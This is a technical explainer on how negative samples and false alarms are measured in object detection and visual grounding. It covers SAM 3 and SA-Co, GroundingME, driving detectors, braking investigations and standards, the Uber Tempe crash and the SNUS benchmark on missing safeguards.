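| | Scores of the boxes on the four hydrants | Score of the box on each of the six other scenes | AP | Scenes without a hydrant that get a box at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.55 | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Detector Y | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.05 | 100% | 0 of 6 |

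Both detectors rank every hydrant above every false box, so both get a perfect AP, but at a threshold of 0.5, X returns a false box on every scene without a hydrant. Raising the threshold to 0.58 would fix this for hydrants. Other phrases might need other thresholds, and AP doesn't reflect that either, because it ranks the boxes for each kind of object separately.

AP falls when a false box outranks a correct one, so negative samples affect it, but for SAM 3 the effect is small. Its AP on MSCOCO is 56.4 over all images, and 58.8 when the test for each kind of object includes only images that contain it. On LVIS the two figures are 52.4 and 54.7. The effect may be small partly because SAM 3 gives few false boxes high scores.

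Carion and colleagues add a practical objection to averaging the AP for each phrase. Their benchmark has tens of thousands of phrases, most of which appear in only one test image, so the average would be mostly noise. An F1 score at a fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it does not count correct rejections, just as on yes/no tests.

### SA-Co and its combined score

The Segment Anything with Concepts (SA-Co) benchmark pairs images with short noun phrases. Its most carefully labelled part, SA-Co/Gold, has 168,900 pairs, and in 84.4% of them the phrase names something that is not in the image. One group of phrases tests attributes by changing a single word, so an image of a pink rose is also paired with "red rose" and "pink flamingo".

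Carion and colleagues score the two halves of the task separately, and count only predictions with a confidence above 0.5:

- The positive F1 measures location. It uses only images that contain the object, matches predicted masks to the labelled ones, and averages F1 over ten overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.
- The presence correlation measures whether the model outputs something exactly when it should. Any mask at all counts as "yes" and an empty output as "no", and the score is the Matthews correlation used for yes/no tests.

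Their product is the main score, classification-gated F1:

$$\text{cgF}_1 = \text{positive } F_1 \times \text{presence correlation}$$

SAM 3 has a positive F1 of 65.9 out of 100 and a presence correlation of 0.82, so its cgF1 is 65.9 × 0.82 = 54.0. A detector that draws a box for every phrase has a presence correlation of zero, so its cgF1 is also zero, however well it places its boxes.

The human score of 72.8 is close to a best case, because three annotators labelled each positive pair and the score compares the two who agreed most. On the pairs with three sets of labels, the two best-matching annotators score 76.2, while two chosen at random score 55.5. Annotators chosen at random also disagree more about whether the object is present, with a presence correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.99 for the best-matching two. SAM 3 gets the same advantage, because its output is scored against whichever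 of the three annotations fits it best. Its score of 54.0 is therefore comparable with 72.8, not with 55.5.

The presence correlation alone does not determine the false-alarm rate. With 84.4% negatives, a correlation of 0.82 could come from a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%, or from a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of about 1.7%. Across SA-Co/Gold, that would mean roughly 5,700 false alarms in the first case and 2,400 in the second.

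The next table compares AP on MSCOCO with results on SA-Co/Gold. The first two columns of figures are for boxes, and the last two are for masks, for which Carion and colleagues publish the separate factors.

| Model | AP, MSCOCO | cgF1, SA-Co/Gold | Positive F1 | Presence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 56.4 | 55.7 | 66.1 | 0.82 |
| DINO-X | 56.0 | 22.5 | 55.2 | 0.38 |
| LLMDet-L | 55.6 | 6.8 | 27.3 | 0.21 |
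| OWLv2 (ensemble) | 46.1 | 24.5 | 42.0 | 0.57 |
| Grounding DINO-T | 45.7 | 3.4 | 16.2 | 0.15 |

Grounding DINO-T, the small version of Grounding DINO, drops from 45.7 on MSCOCO to 3.4 on SA-Co/Gold. The two scores are on different scales, and absent objects are only part of the reason for the drop. MSCOCO has 80 everyday object categories, whereas SA-Co/Gold has 51,800 phrases, including "kefir" and "pastille". The model's positive F1 of 16.2 shows that it often fails to find or outline objects that are present. It would score about 13 with SAM 3's presence correlation and its own positive F1, and about 10 with its own presence correlation and SAM 3's positive F1, so either weakness alone would be enough for a very low score.

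The threshold of 0.5 probably did not cause this result. Carion and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 for this model and used 0.4 because it gave the best cgF1 on LVIS. They also gave the model 30 phrases at a time, which worked much better than one at a time.

DINO-X's results isolate the effect of absent objects better. On the attribute phrases, its positive F1 is 74.0, slightly above SAM 3's 72.0, but its presence correlation is 0.42, against 0.76 for SAM 3. With a positive F1 that high, DINO-X cannot be missing most of the objects that are present, so its low correlation must come largely from masks it draws for absent objects. Its cgF1 on these phrases is 31.0, compared with 54.9 for SAM 3.

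SAM 3 has an advantage in all these comparisons because its training data was collected in much the same way as the test data. It has a similar advantage on the driving images in another part of SA-Co, which come from BDD100K, a collection of US road recordings that also supplied training images. On these images, SAM 3's presence correlation is 0.78 and Grounding DINO-T's is 0.17.

### Separating "is it there?" from "where is it?"

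To judge whether an image contains a frying pan, a network may need the whole scene, but to place a box it needs local detail. Carion and colleagues argue that making each of the 200 slots do both jobs harms both. They added a presence token, an extra slot that produces a single score for the whole image, the probability that the object is there at all. The final score of each box is

$$s_i = p(\text{box } i \text{ matches} \mid \text{object present}) \times p(\text{object present})$$

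Suppose an image contains a saucepan and no frying pan. The box around the saucepan might get 0.9 for the first factor, which is scored as if a frying pan were present, because the saucepan is the closest match. If the presence score is 0.1, the final score is 0.09 and the program discards the box. The same presence score applies to all 200 boxes, so a low one suppresses them all.

The box scores are trained only on images that contain the object, while the presence token is trained on all images. When Carion and colleagues followed the usual practice of also training the box scores to be low on images without the object, cgF1 fell from 54.0 to 52.2.

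They tested the presence token by training a model with it and one without:

| | Positive F1 | Presence correlation | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without presence token | 65.4 | 0.77 | 50.7 |
| With presence token | 63.4 | 0.82 | 52.2 |

A test with only positive samples would have shown only a two-point loss. The loss probably comes from multiplying the box score by the presence score. A half-hidden frying pan that scores 0.7 on both ends up at 0.49, just below the threshold. Accuracy also drops in counting tests, where every image contains the object. On CountBench, it was 94.0% without the presence token and 89.3% with it, so Carion and colleagues turned the token off for counting.

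### Training on hard negatives

A larger improvement came from the training data. Carion and colleagues generated hard negatives from phrases that described something in the image. They used a program to look up related concepts in a large graph of terms, so that "gray Siamese cat" led to "tabby cat", "Chihuahua" and "dog". They also used a language model to propose things that look similar.

They then ran the current version of SAM 3 on each proposed phrase. If it produced no mask, they discarded the phrase as too easy. If it produced one, they kept the phrase only when the mask largely covered the object that the original phrase described. When the proposed phrase is "tabby cat", a mask around the Siamese cat is a mistake, but a mask elsewhere might mark a real tabby that nobody had labelled. The overlap rule therefore removes some wrongly labelled negatives as well as easy ones.

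The table shows how the number of hard negatives per training image affects the scores. The scores are lower than those of the released SAM 3 because these models had shorter training.

| Hard negatives per image | Positive F1 | Presence correlation | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.4 | 0.44 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 62.9 | 0.62 | 39.4 |
| 15 | 62.4 | 0.67 | 41.8 |
| 30 | 62.8 | 0.68 | 43.0 |

Training with hard negatives barely changes the positive F1, so all the benefit is in the presence correlation. The first five hard negatives provide three quarters of that benefit. On positive samples alone, the model trained without hard negatives performs as well as the one trained with 30.

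The finished model is still weak at judging presence. Carion and colleagues replaced its presence score with the judgement of a separate VLM they had trained to check whether any instance of a phrase lacked a mask. cgF1 rose from 54.0 to 61.2, and the presence correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.86. Positive F1 rose from 65.9 to 70.8 because the new score also brought the final box scores closer to their correct levels.

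### Objects the presence score rejects

The presence token can also suppress detections of objects that are there. In *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026) ran SAM 3 on test sets where every image contains the requested object and measured how often it returned at least one detection.

| Test images | Phrase | Images with a detection |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent objects | "glass" | 93% |
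| Transparent objects | "see-through object" | 1% |
| Camouflaged animals | the animal's name | 67% |
| Camouflaged animals | "camouflaged animal" | 6% |

SAM 3 had often located the objects even when it rejected the phrase. For the phrase "camouflaged object", the average overlap between its output and the correct region was 0.010. When Wu and colleagues fixed the presence score at 1 and changed nothing else, the overlap rose to 0.469. The newer SAM 3.1 rejected the same kinds of phrase almost as often.

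An empty output for "see-through object" is therefore weak evidence that an image contains no glass. Fixing the presence score at 1 doesn't solve this, because the model can then no longer return an empty output. Wu and colleagues instead trained a separate presence decoder on images verified to lack the concept, without letting this training change the part that locates objects.

SAM 3 also makes the opposite error. Wu and colleagues cite CAFE, a test with edited images, in which SAM 3 and other models often returned accurate masks for misleading phrases.

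### Descriptions that fit nothing

A longer description can fail to match an image in more ways than a single noun can. For example, a photograph may show a boy and a white shirt but no boy in a white shirt. Conventional object localization tests leave out such descriptions.

*GRES* (2023) introduced gRefCOCO, a dataset whose descriptions can match one object, several or none. According to *Latent Expression Generation for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2025), the dataset contains 278,232 descriptions of 19,994 images, and 32,202 descriptions (11.6%) have no target. The original task was to mark pixels, and *GREx* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended it to boxes. *Latent Expression Generation* handles descriptions with no target much as SAM 3 handles absent objects, by adding an "empty" token trained to recognise them.

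*GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, aimed at VLMs. It has 1,005 descriptions of objects in crowded, high-resolution images. The researchers introduced a small error into 201 of them, so that nothing in the image fits and the correct output is "null". One describes a child with light hair in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the only similar child wears short sleeves and blue shorts.

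Of the 25 VLMs tested with reasoning turned off, 16 rejected none of the 201 descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most, 14 (7.0%). Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest overall accuracy, 45.1%, but rejected none. Larger models were better at locating objects but not at rejecting descriptions.

These items resemble the look-alike questions in PVFH-Bench and raise a similar doubt. A user who misremembers the colour of a child's trousers may want the nearest match, so a box can be helpful. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B identified the trousers as the wrong colour in its reasoning, attributed the mismatch to a mistaken description and drew the box anyway. A stricter instruction about when to return "null" might have changed that output.

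Reasoning helped a little here, whereas in PVFH-Bench it made models accept more false premises. With reasoning, Qwen3-VL-235B rejected an average of 5.7% of the descriptions. Li and colleagues then generated 16 responses to each item and had a second copy of the model choose the one with the best reasoning, which raised the rejection rate to 15.9%. The rate was 11.0% when the second copy was given only the final answers.

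They also tested whether models fail because their training data contain too few negative samples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 30,000 descriptions from an older dataset, RefCOCOg, after changing some descriptions to match nothing in the image.

| Negative : positive training items | Correct boxes, target present | Correct rejections, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 88.2% | 30.5% |
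| 1 : 8 | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| 1 : 4 | 89.9% | 87.9% |
| 1 : 2 | 88.1% | 92.3% |
| 1 : 1 | 86.8% | 94.8% |
| 2 : 1 | 83.1% | 97.3% |

On new items of the same kind, a small share of negatives was enough to teach the model to reject absent targets, without reducing hits on present ones. Higher shares did reduce hits somewhat. But the total stayed at 30,000 training examples, so adding negatives also meant removing positives, and the two effects can't be separated from the table. In SAM 3's training, by contrast, positive F1 held steady as hard negatives increased.

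The improvement carried over poorly to GroundingME. Rejections there rose from 0% to at most 27.9%, while accuracy on the other 804 items fell from 38.8% to 33.0% or lower. Even a model with the best of both results would be only about 32% accurate overall, compared with 31.0% before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models had become more likely to return nothing, which made them miss many objects that were present in difficult scenes.

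### Unfamiliar objects on the road

Many driving detectors use a fixed list of labels instead of taking phrases as input. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) lists the ten labels for a detector trained on BDD100K: pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign. A deer on the road is none of these, so the detector should not draw a box around it. If it labels the deer "pedestrian", that is a false alarm for pedestrians, even though there is a real object there.

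An ordinary test set can fail to reveal that a detector reports absent objects, because it contains mostly the kinds of objects the detector learned. Researchers therefore test detectors on images of unfamiliar objects, which are negative samples for every label the detector can assign. They usually add a second score for how familiar each detected object looks, and discard boxes that score too low.

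A common measure, FPR95, sets the cut-off so that 95% of the detections on familiar objects remain, then gives the false-alarm rate, which is the share of detections on unfamiliar objects that also remain. Suppose a detector has boxed 1,000 familiar objects and 200 unfamiliar ones. If the cut-off keeps 950 of the familiar objects and 60 of the unfamiliar ones, FPR95 is 30%. FPR95 counts only objects that the detector has boxed, so it doesn't measure how often the detector boxes unfamiliar objects.

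One remedy is to train with artificial examples of unfamiliar objects. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* compares several ways of making these examples for VOS, a method that creates them inside the network rather than as images. In tests with Pascal VOC, generating images either made training unstable or harmed detection of familiar objects. Adding "unfamiliar" as another label worked no better, because it made classification harder.

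An open-vocabulary detector can search for unfamiliar things by name, but its results may depend heavily on the name used. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) placed generated objects on roads and found that detection varied even between generic phrases with similar meanings. The errors were missed objects, but the sensitivity to wording resembles SAM 3's different treatment of "glass" and "see-through object".

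Ordinary images that contain none of the target objects are also useful in training. *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector for barriers, traffic cones and vertical panels. Raising the share of these images in its training data from 10% to 60% reduced false positives by over 80% and misses by 25%. A stricter threshold alone could not have reduced misses, so the detector had become better at telling roadwork objects from other things.

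Some classes still had false-positive rates of up to 6%, and the developers then raised the thresholds to 0.75 for barriers and 0.7 for cones and panels. Precision came close to 100% in every class, but misses increased. Most of the remaining false positives were in real roadwork scenes, where one would expect to see a barrier or a cone.

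## What false reports cost in use

The developers of the roadwork detector raised its thresholds until nearly every report was correct, accepting more misses as a result. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error where the system is used.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a system has to decide whether to act on a possible object, for example by braking for a possible pedestrian. Let *p* be the probability that the object is there, *C*_FA the cost of acting when it is absent, and *C*_miss the cost of not acting when it is present. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_FA and not acting has an expected cost of *pC*_miss. Acting is cheaper when

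$$p > \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing a person is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability that someone is there is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. It should therefore brake even when it is 98% likely that nobody is there.

Model C is an invented model with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. At a prevalence of 1%, only 31% of its reports are correct. If the car should brake whenever the probability of an object is above 1%, it should still brake for every report. But if a false alarm were half as bad as a miss, that threshold would rise to 33%, and the car would do better to ignore the model's reports.

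The rule assumes that the probability is accurate, but a detector's confidence score of 0.3 may not mean that the object is there 30% of the time. It also requires the harm from both kinds of error to be measured on one scale, so someone has to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one injury. It allows only two choices, although a car can also sound a warning or slow down gently, and each of these has its own harms and therefore its own threshold. Finally, it treats every decision separately, but the hundredth false alarm may be more harmful than the first if drivers have started to ignore the warnings.

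For a model that only answers "yes" or "no", the expected cost per case is

$$\text{Cost} = \pi\, C_{\text{miss}}(1-H) + (1-\pi)\, C_{\text{FA}}\, F$$

where π is now the prevalence in use. Accuracy on an evenly split test gives the two error rates equal weight. That matches their real costs only if π*C*_miss equals (1 − π)*C*_FA, which at a prevalence of 1% means that a miss costs exactly 99 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs more than that, the test gives misses too little weight.

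### Needless braking

In their work on BetterCheck, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues write that an invented road user makes the car slow down unnecessarily, while an overlooked one could lead to disastrous decisions. This is a common view of such errors in driving.

A US investigation of Tesla cars supports the first half of this view. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened it in February 2022 after drivers reported sudden braking on clear roads while Autopilot or another driver-assistance feature was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation in June, covers 695,000 cars and 25,900 reported incidents, with duplicates removed. NHTSA identified no collisions.

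At highway speed, the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. They stayed in their lanes and did not stop, and drivers usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator. By the rule of three, zero collisions in 25,900 incidents would put the collision rate below about one in 8,600, provided the incidents were independent and drivers would have reported any collision.

NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said this was not a finding that no defect exists. Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022 to address the problem. But complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, so their number is a poor measure of how often the cars braked. The cause of each slowdown is also uncertain. Many drivers mentioned shadows on the road, and some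 of the data were consistent with a link to Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

These errors did little harm because the braking was brief and a driver was there to override it, but other false alarms have stopped a vehicle completely. NHTSA began investigating certain Freightliner trucks in 2023 after 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle on the road, and in some cases the truck stopped in its lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. That investigation is still open.

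A simple calculation shows why a full stop is more dangerous. If the driver behind copies the braking after a reaction time *t*, the gap between the vehicles shrinks by

$$\text{lost gap} = t \times \text{speed lost}$$

A driver following one second behind another vehicle at 65 mph has a gap of 29 metres. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 10 metres when the vehicle ahead slows by 15 mph, and by 44 metres when it brakes to a stop. The gap is enough for the slowdown but not for the stop. A falsely reported road user can therefore also cause a serious crash, depending on how hard the vehicle brakes, for how long, and what is behind it.

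### Negative samples in a braking standard

US federal regulations include negative samples in their tests of automatic emergency braking. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) sets out tests in which a car must brake and others in which it must not brake hard.

| | Car has to brake | Car must not brake hard |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | A stopped, slower or braking car ahead; a pedestrian crossing, standing or walking along the road | A steel plate lying on the road; a gap between two parked cars |
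| Test speeds | 10 to 100 km/h for cars, 10 to 65 km/h for pedestrians | 80 km/h |
| Light | Daylight, and also darkness for some pedestrian tests | Daylight |
| To pass | No collision | Less than 0.25 g of braking beyond what the driver applies |

The steel plate is the kind that road crews lay over trenches. It is 25 mm thick, and a car can safely drive over it. The two parked cars are 4.5 metres apart, so the test car can pass between them.

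A car can give a false collision warning or brake lightly and still pass both tests, so whether a false alarm counts as a failure depends on what the car does next. The limit of 0.25 g is a loss of 5.5 mph every second. The typical Tesla slowdowns work out to average decelerations of about 0.15 to 0.9 g, so many would have exceeded it. However, the standard covers only emergency braking, and NHTSA treats the Tesla slowdowns as a separate matter.

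Two scenes at one speed are a small sample of the things that could trigger false braking, and neither scene contains anything that looks like a pedestrian. The test conditions also rule out some likely causes of false alarms. Test cars may not pass under bridges or overhead signs, nothing but the test objects may stand within 7.4 metres of their path, and testers avoid driving towards or away from a low sun. These conditions make the tests repeatable, but a car could pass both tests and still brake for a shadow. According to Land Line, truck drivers have told regulators that shadows from overpasses and guardrails on curves set off false braking.

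NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The current text applies to most new cars from September 2029. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that NHTSA has proposed a delay until September 2031 to give carmakers time to make the systems reliable. The agency might reconsider the requirement if evidence shows that unexpected braking is a significant danger, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*.

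### A delay meant to prevent false alarms

Measures against false alarms can worsen the response to a real object. In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table is based on the board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

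| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Not moving, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | Not moving, or travelling in the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Not moving, not in the car's path |
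| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system detected something on the road 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified it as a pedestrian. Whether this counts as a miss depends on the question, since the system could have correctly answered "Is there anything on the road?" while getting "Is there a person on the road?" wrong. The label mattered because the system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed, and without them it could not tell that the pedestrian was crossing.

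Whenever the system identified an emergency, it did not brake for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator at the start of this delay. Uber's group told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. Its test cars had already been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of these another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. Needless braking can cause such crashes, but the count does not show how many of the 25 it caused.

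A second rule affected the outcome. The system limited its own braking to 7 m/s², and if that could not prevent a collision, it did not brake hard merely to make the collision less severe. Removing only the delay might therefore have started the same gradual slowdown one second earlier.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the two rules' combined effect. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the impact speed would have been about 31 to 35 mph. The delay probably made the crash worse, but most of the available time had passed during the preceding four seconds, while the label kept changing.

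Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber's system switched it off. One reason was that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the results probably overstate how well the system would have performed.

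The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors.

Uber's group had assumed that a missed emergency would do little harm because an attentive operator would deal with it, so it gave the system a high threshold for braking. With an inattentive operator, the same miss was fatal, so the threshold was far too high. After the crash, the group changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to brake as hard as its limit allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision.

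Shorter delays are a more defensible way to filter false alarms. Suppose model C examines ten frames a second, and the car brakes only after reports in three frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of false reports in all three frames falls to 0.0008%, but errors caused by a poster are not independent. A car at 45 mph also travels another 4 metres during the extra 0.2 seconds, and the chance of detecting a real pedestrian in all of the first three frames is only 73%.

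### The response to an alarm

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the people who receive it respond. In October 2025, a gun-detection system in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a crisp packet. An error like that does little harm if a guard looks at the picture and dismisses it, but it could lead to a death if armed police are sent to confront the person holding the packet.

One system can therefore need more than one threshold. Suppose we assign a loss of 1,000 units to overlooking a gun, 0.1 to having a guard glance at a picture, and 100 to sending armed police to an innocent person. Asking a guard to look is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a gun exceeds 0.01%, but sending armed police is worthwhile only when it exceeds about 9%. A false-alarm rate measured on photographs covers only the first step. To predict the harm, a tester also needs to know how often the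 guard wrongly confirms an alarm and whether the police respond before the guard has finished checking.

### When the absence is the danger

In the examples so far, the object itself has been the danger, but with a helmet, a machine guard or a fire extinguisher, the danger is that the object is missing. A model that reports a guard on a grinder that has none hides a hazard, while overlooking a guard that is there leads only to an unnecessary warning.

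The threshold reverses when the system allows work to continue because a guard is in place. If missing a hazard is 99 times as harmful as stopping work needlessly, the system should allow the work only when the guard is at least 99% likely to be there.

The next table compares model C with model D, which has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Both are applied to 1,000 street scenes, 50 of which have a pedestrian in the way, and to 1,000 grinders, 800 of which have a guard. The more dangerous error has a weight of 99 and the other has a weight of 1.

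| | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, model C | 5 | 19 | 514 |
| Pedestrians, model D | 1 | 95 | 194 |
| Guards, model C | 80 | 4 | 476 |
| Guards, model D | 16 | 20 | 1,996 |

Model D is much better for pedestrians and much worse for guards, although the two models tie on an evenly split test.

### SNUS

*Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SNUS, a dataset about missing safeguards. It has 12,118 images of places such as roads and construction sites, each with a caption that gives only what is missing or inadequate. One caption, for an image of a man using an angle grinder, lists a protective guard on the grinder, a face shield and a nearby fire extinguisher as missing.

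Some images come from the web and others from image generators. GPT-4o listed what was missing from each, language models turned the lists into captions, and people reviewed the captions to remove errors. Reviewers can delete a false statement more easily than they can notice a hazard that GPT-4o left out, so the captions may be incomplete. Some statements are also hard to check from a picture, such as the grinder caption's claims that the man's clothing is not flame-resistant and that two gas cylinders are closer together than standards allow.

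Jiang and colleagues had 13 models write such captions for the test images. Their scoring program extracts the statements of absence from each caption and compares them with the reference, first by exact match, then by synonym and similar meaning. Another model checks statements that are not in the reference and accepts those whose correction would make the scene safer. Anything still unmatched gets partial credit for similar wording. The program calculates precision and recall for missing objects, relations and attributes. The overall score is a weighted average of the three F1 scores, with objects counting for half.

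Precision and recall here refer to reports of absence. Recall is the share of the listed missing objects that the model mentioned.

| Model | Precision, missing objects | Recall, missing objects | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 45.1% | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.4% | 44.7% | 49.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 45.4% | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 34.8% | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.0% | 37.0% | 42.5 |
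| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 34.7% | 42.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.4% | 6.0% | 9.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuned on SNUS | 95.4% | 51.1% | 52.8 |

Every model that had not been fine-tuned left out more than half of the missing objects. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards describing what is visible. But GPT-4o mentioned only about a third of the objects on lists it had drafted itself, which suggests the instructions and caption length also matter. Fine-tuning brought seven quite different models to nearly the same overall score, between 51.5 and 53.7. They may have learned which items these captions usually mention, as well as how to look for hazards.

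The most relevant result for false alarms comes from a test of older caption-scoring methods. Jiang and colleagues removed words such as "no" and "not" from the reference captions, so that the captions described the missing safeguards as present and hid every hazard. These false captions scored 94.6 out of 100 on SPICE, which compares the objects and relations in two captions. The best real model scored 42.8.

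The new score gives the same captions zero, but only because they contain no statements of absence. An empty caption would also get zero. The program discards statements about what is present before it compares anything, so a model that falsely reports a guard scores no lower than one that never mentions the guard. On a building site, the false report is worse, because a supervisor who reads that the guard is fitted may not go and look.

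SNUS therefore measures unmentioned hazards, not false reports of safeguards. The evidence that its scores match expert judgement is also weak. The "expert" was GPT-4o, which had also drafted the labels, so the correlation of 0.76 measures agreement between two automatic methods.

### Choosing the weights

A test writer could turn the SNUS images into ordinary negative samples by asking "Is there a guard on this grinder?" and adding matching pictures of grinders with guards. The false-alarm rate would then directly measure the dangerous error, which is reporting a guard that is absent. A model that reports every guard as missing would have a hit rate of zero.

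The weights given to misses and false alarms should depend on how a system is used as well as on the object it detects. A car that overlooks a person may hit them, so its test should weight misses heavily. A system that checks whether a lifeguard is at a swimming pool also looks for a person, but the dangerous error there is reporting a lifeguard who is absent. The two systems could use the same detector and the same photographs and still need opposite weights. If a benchmark publishes hit rates and false-alarm rates separately, people evaluating either system can apply the weights that suit it.
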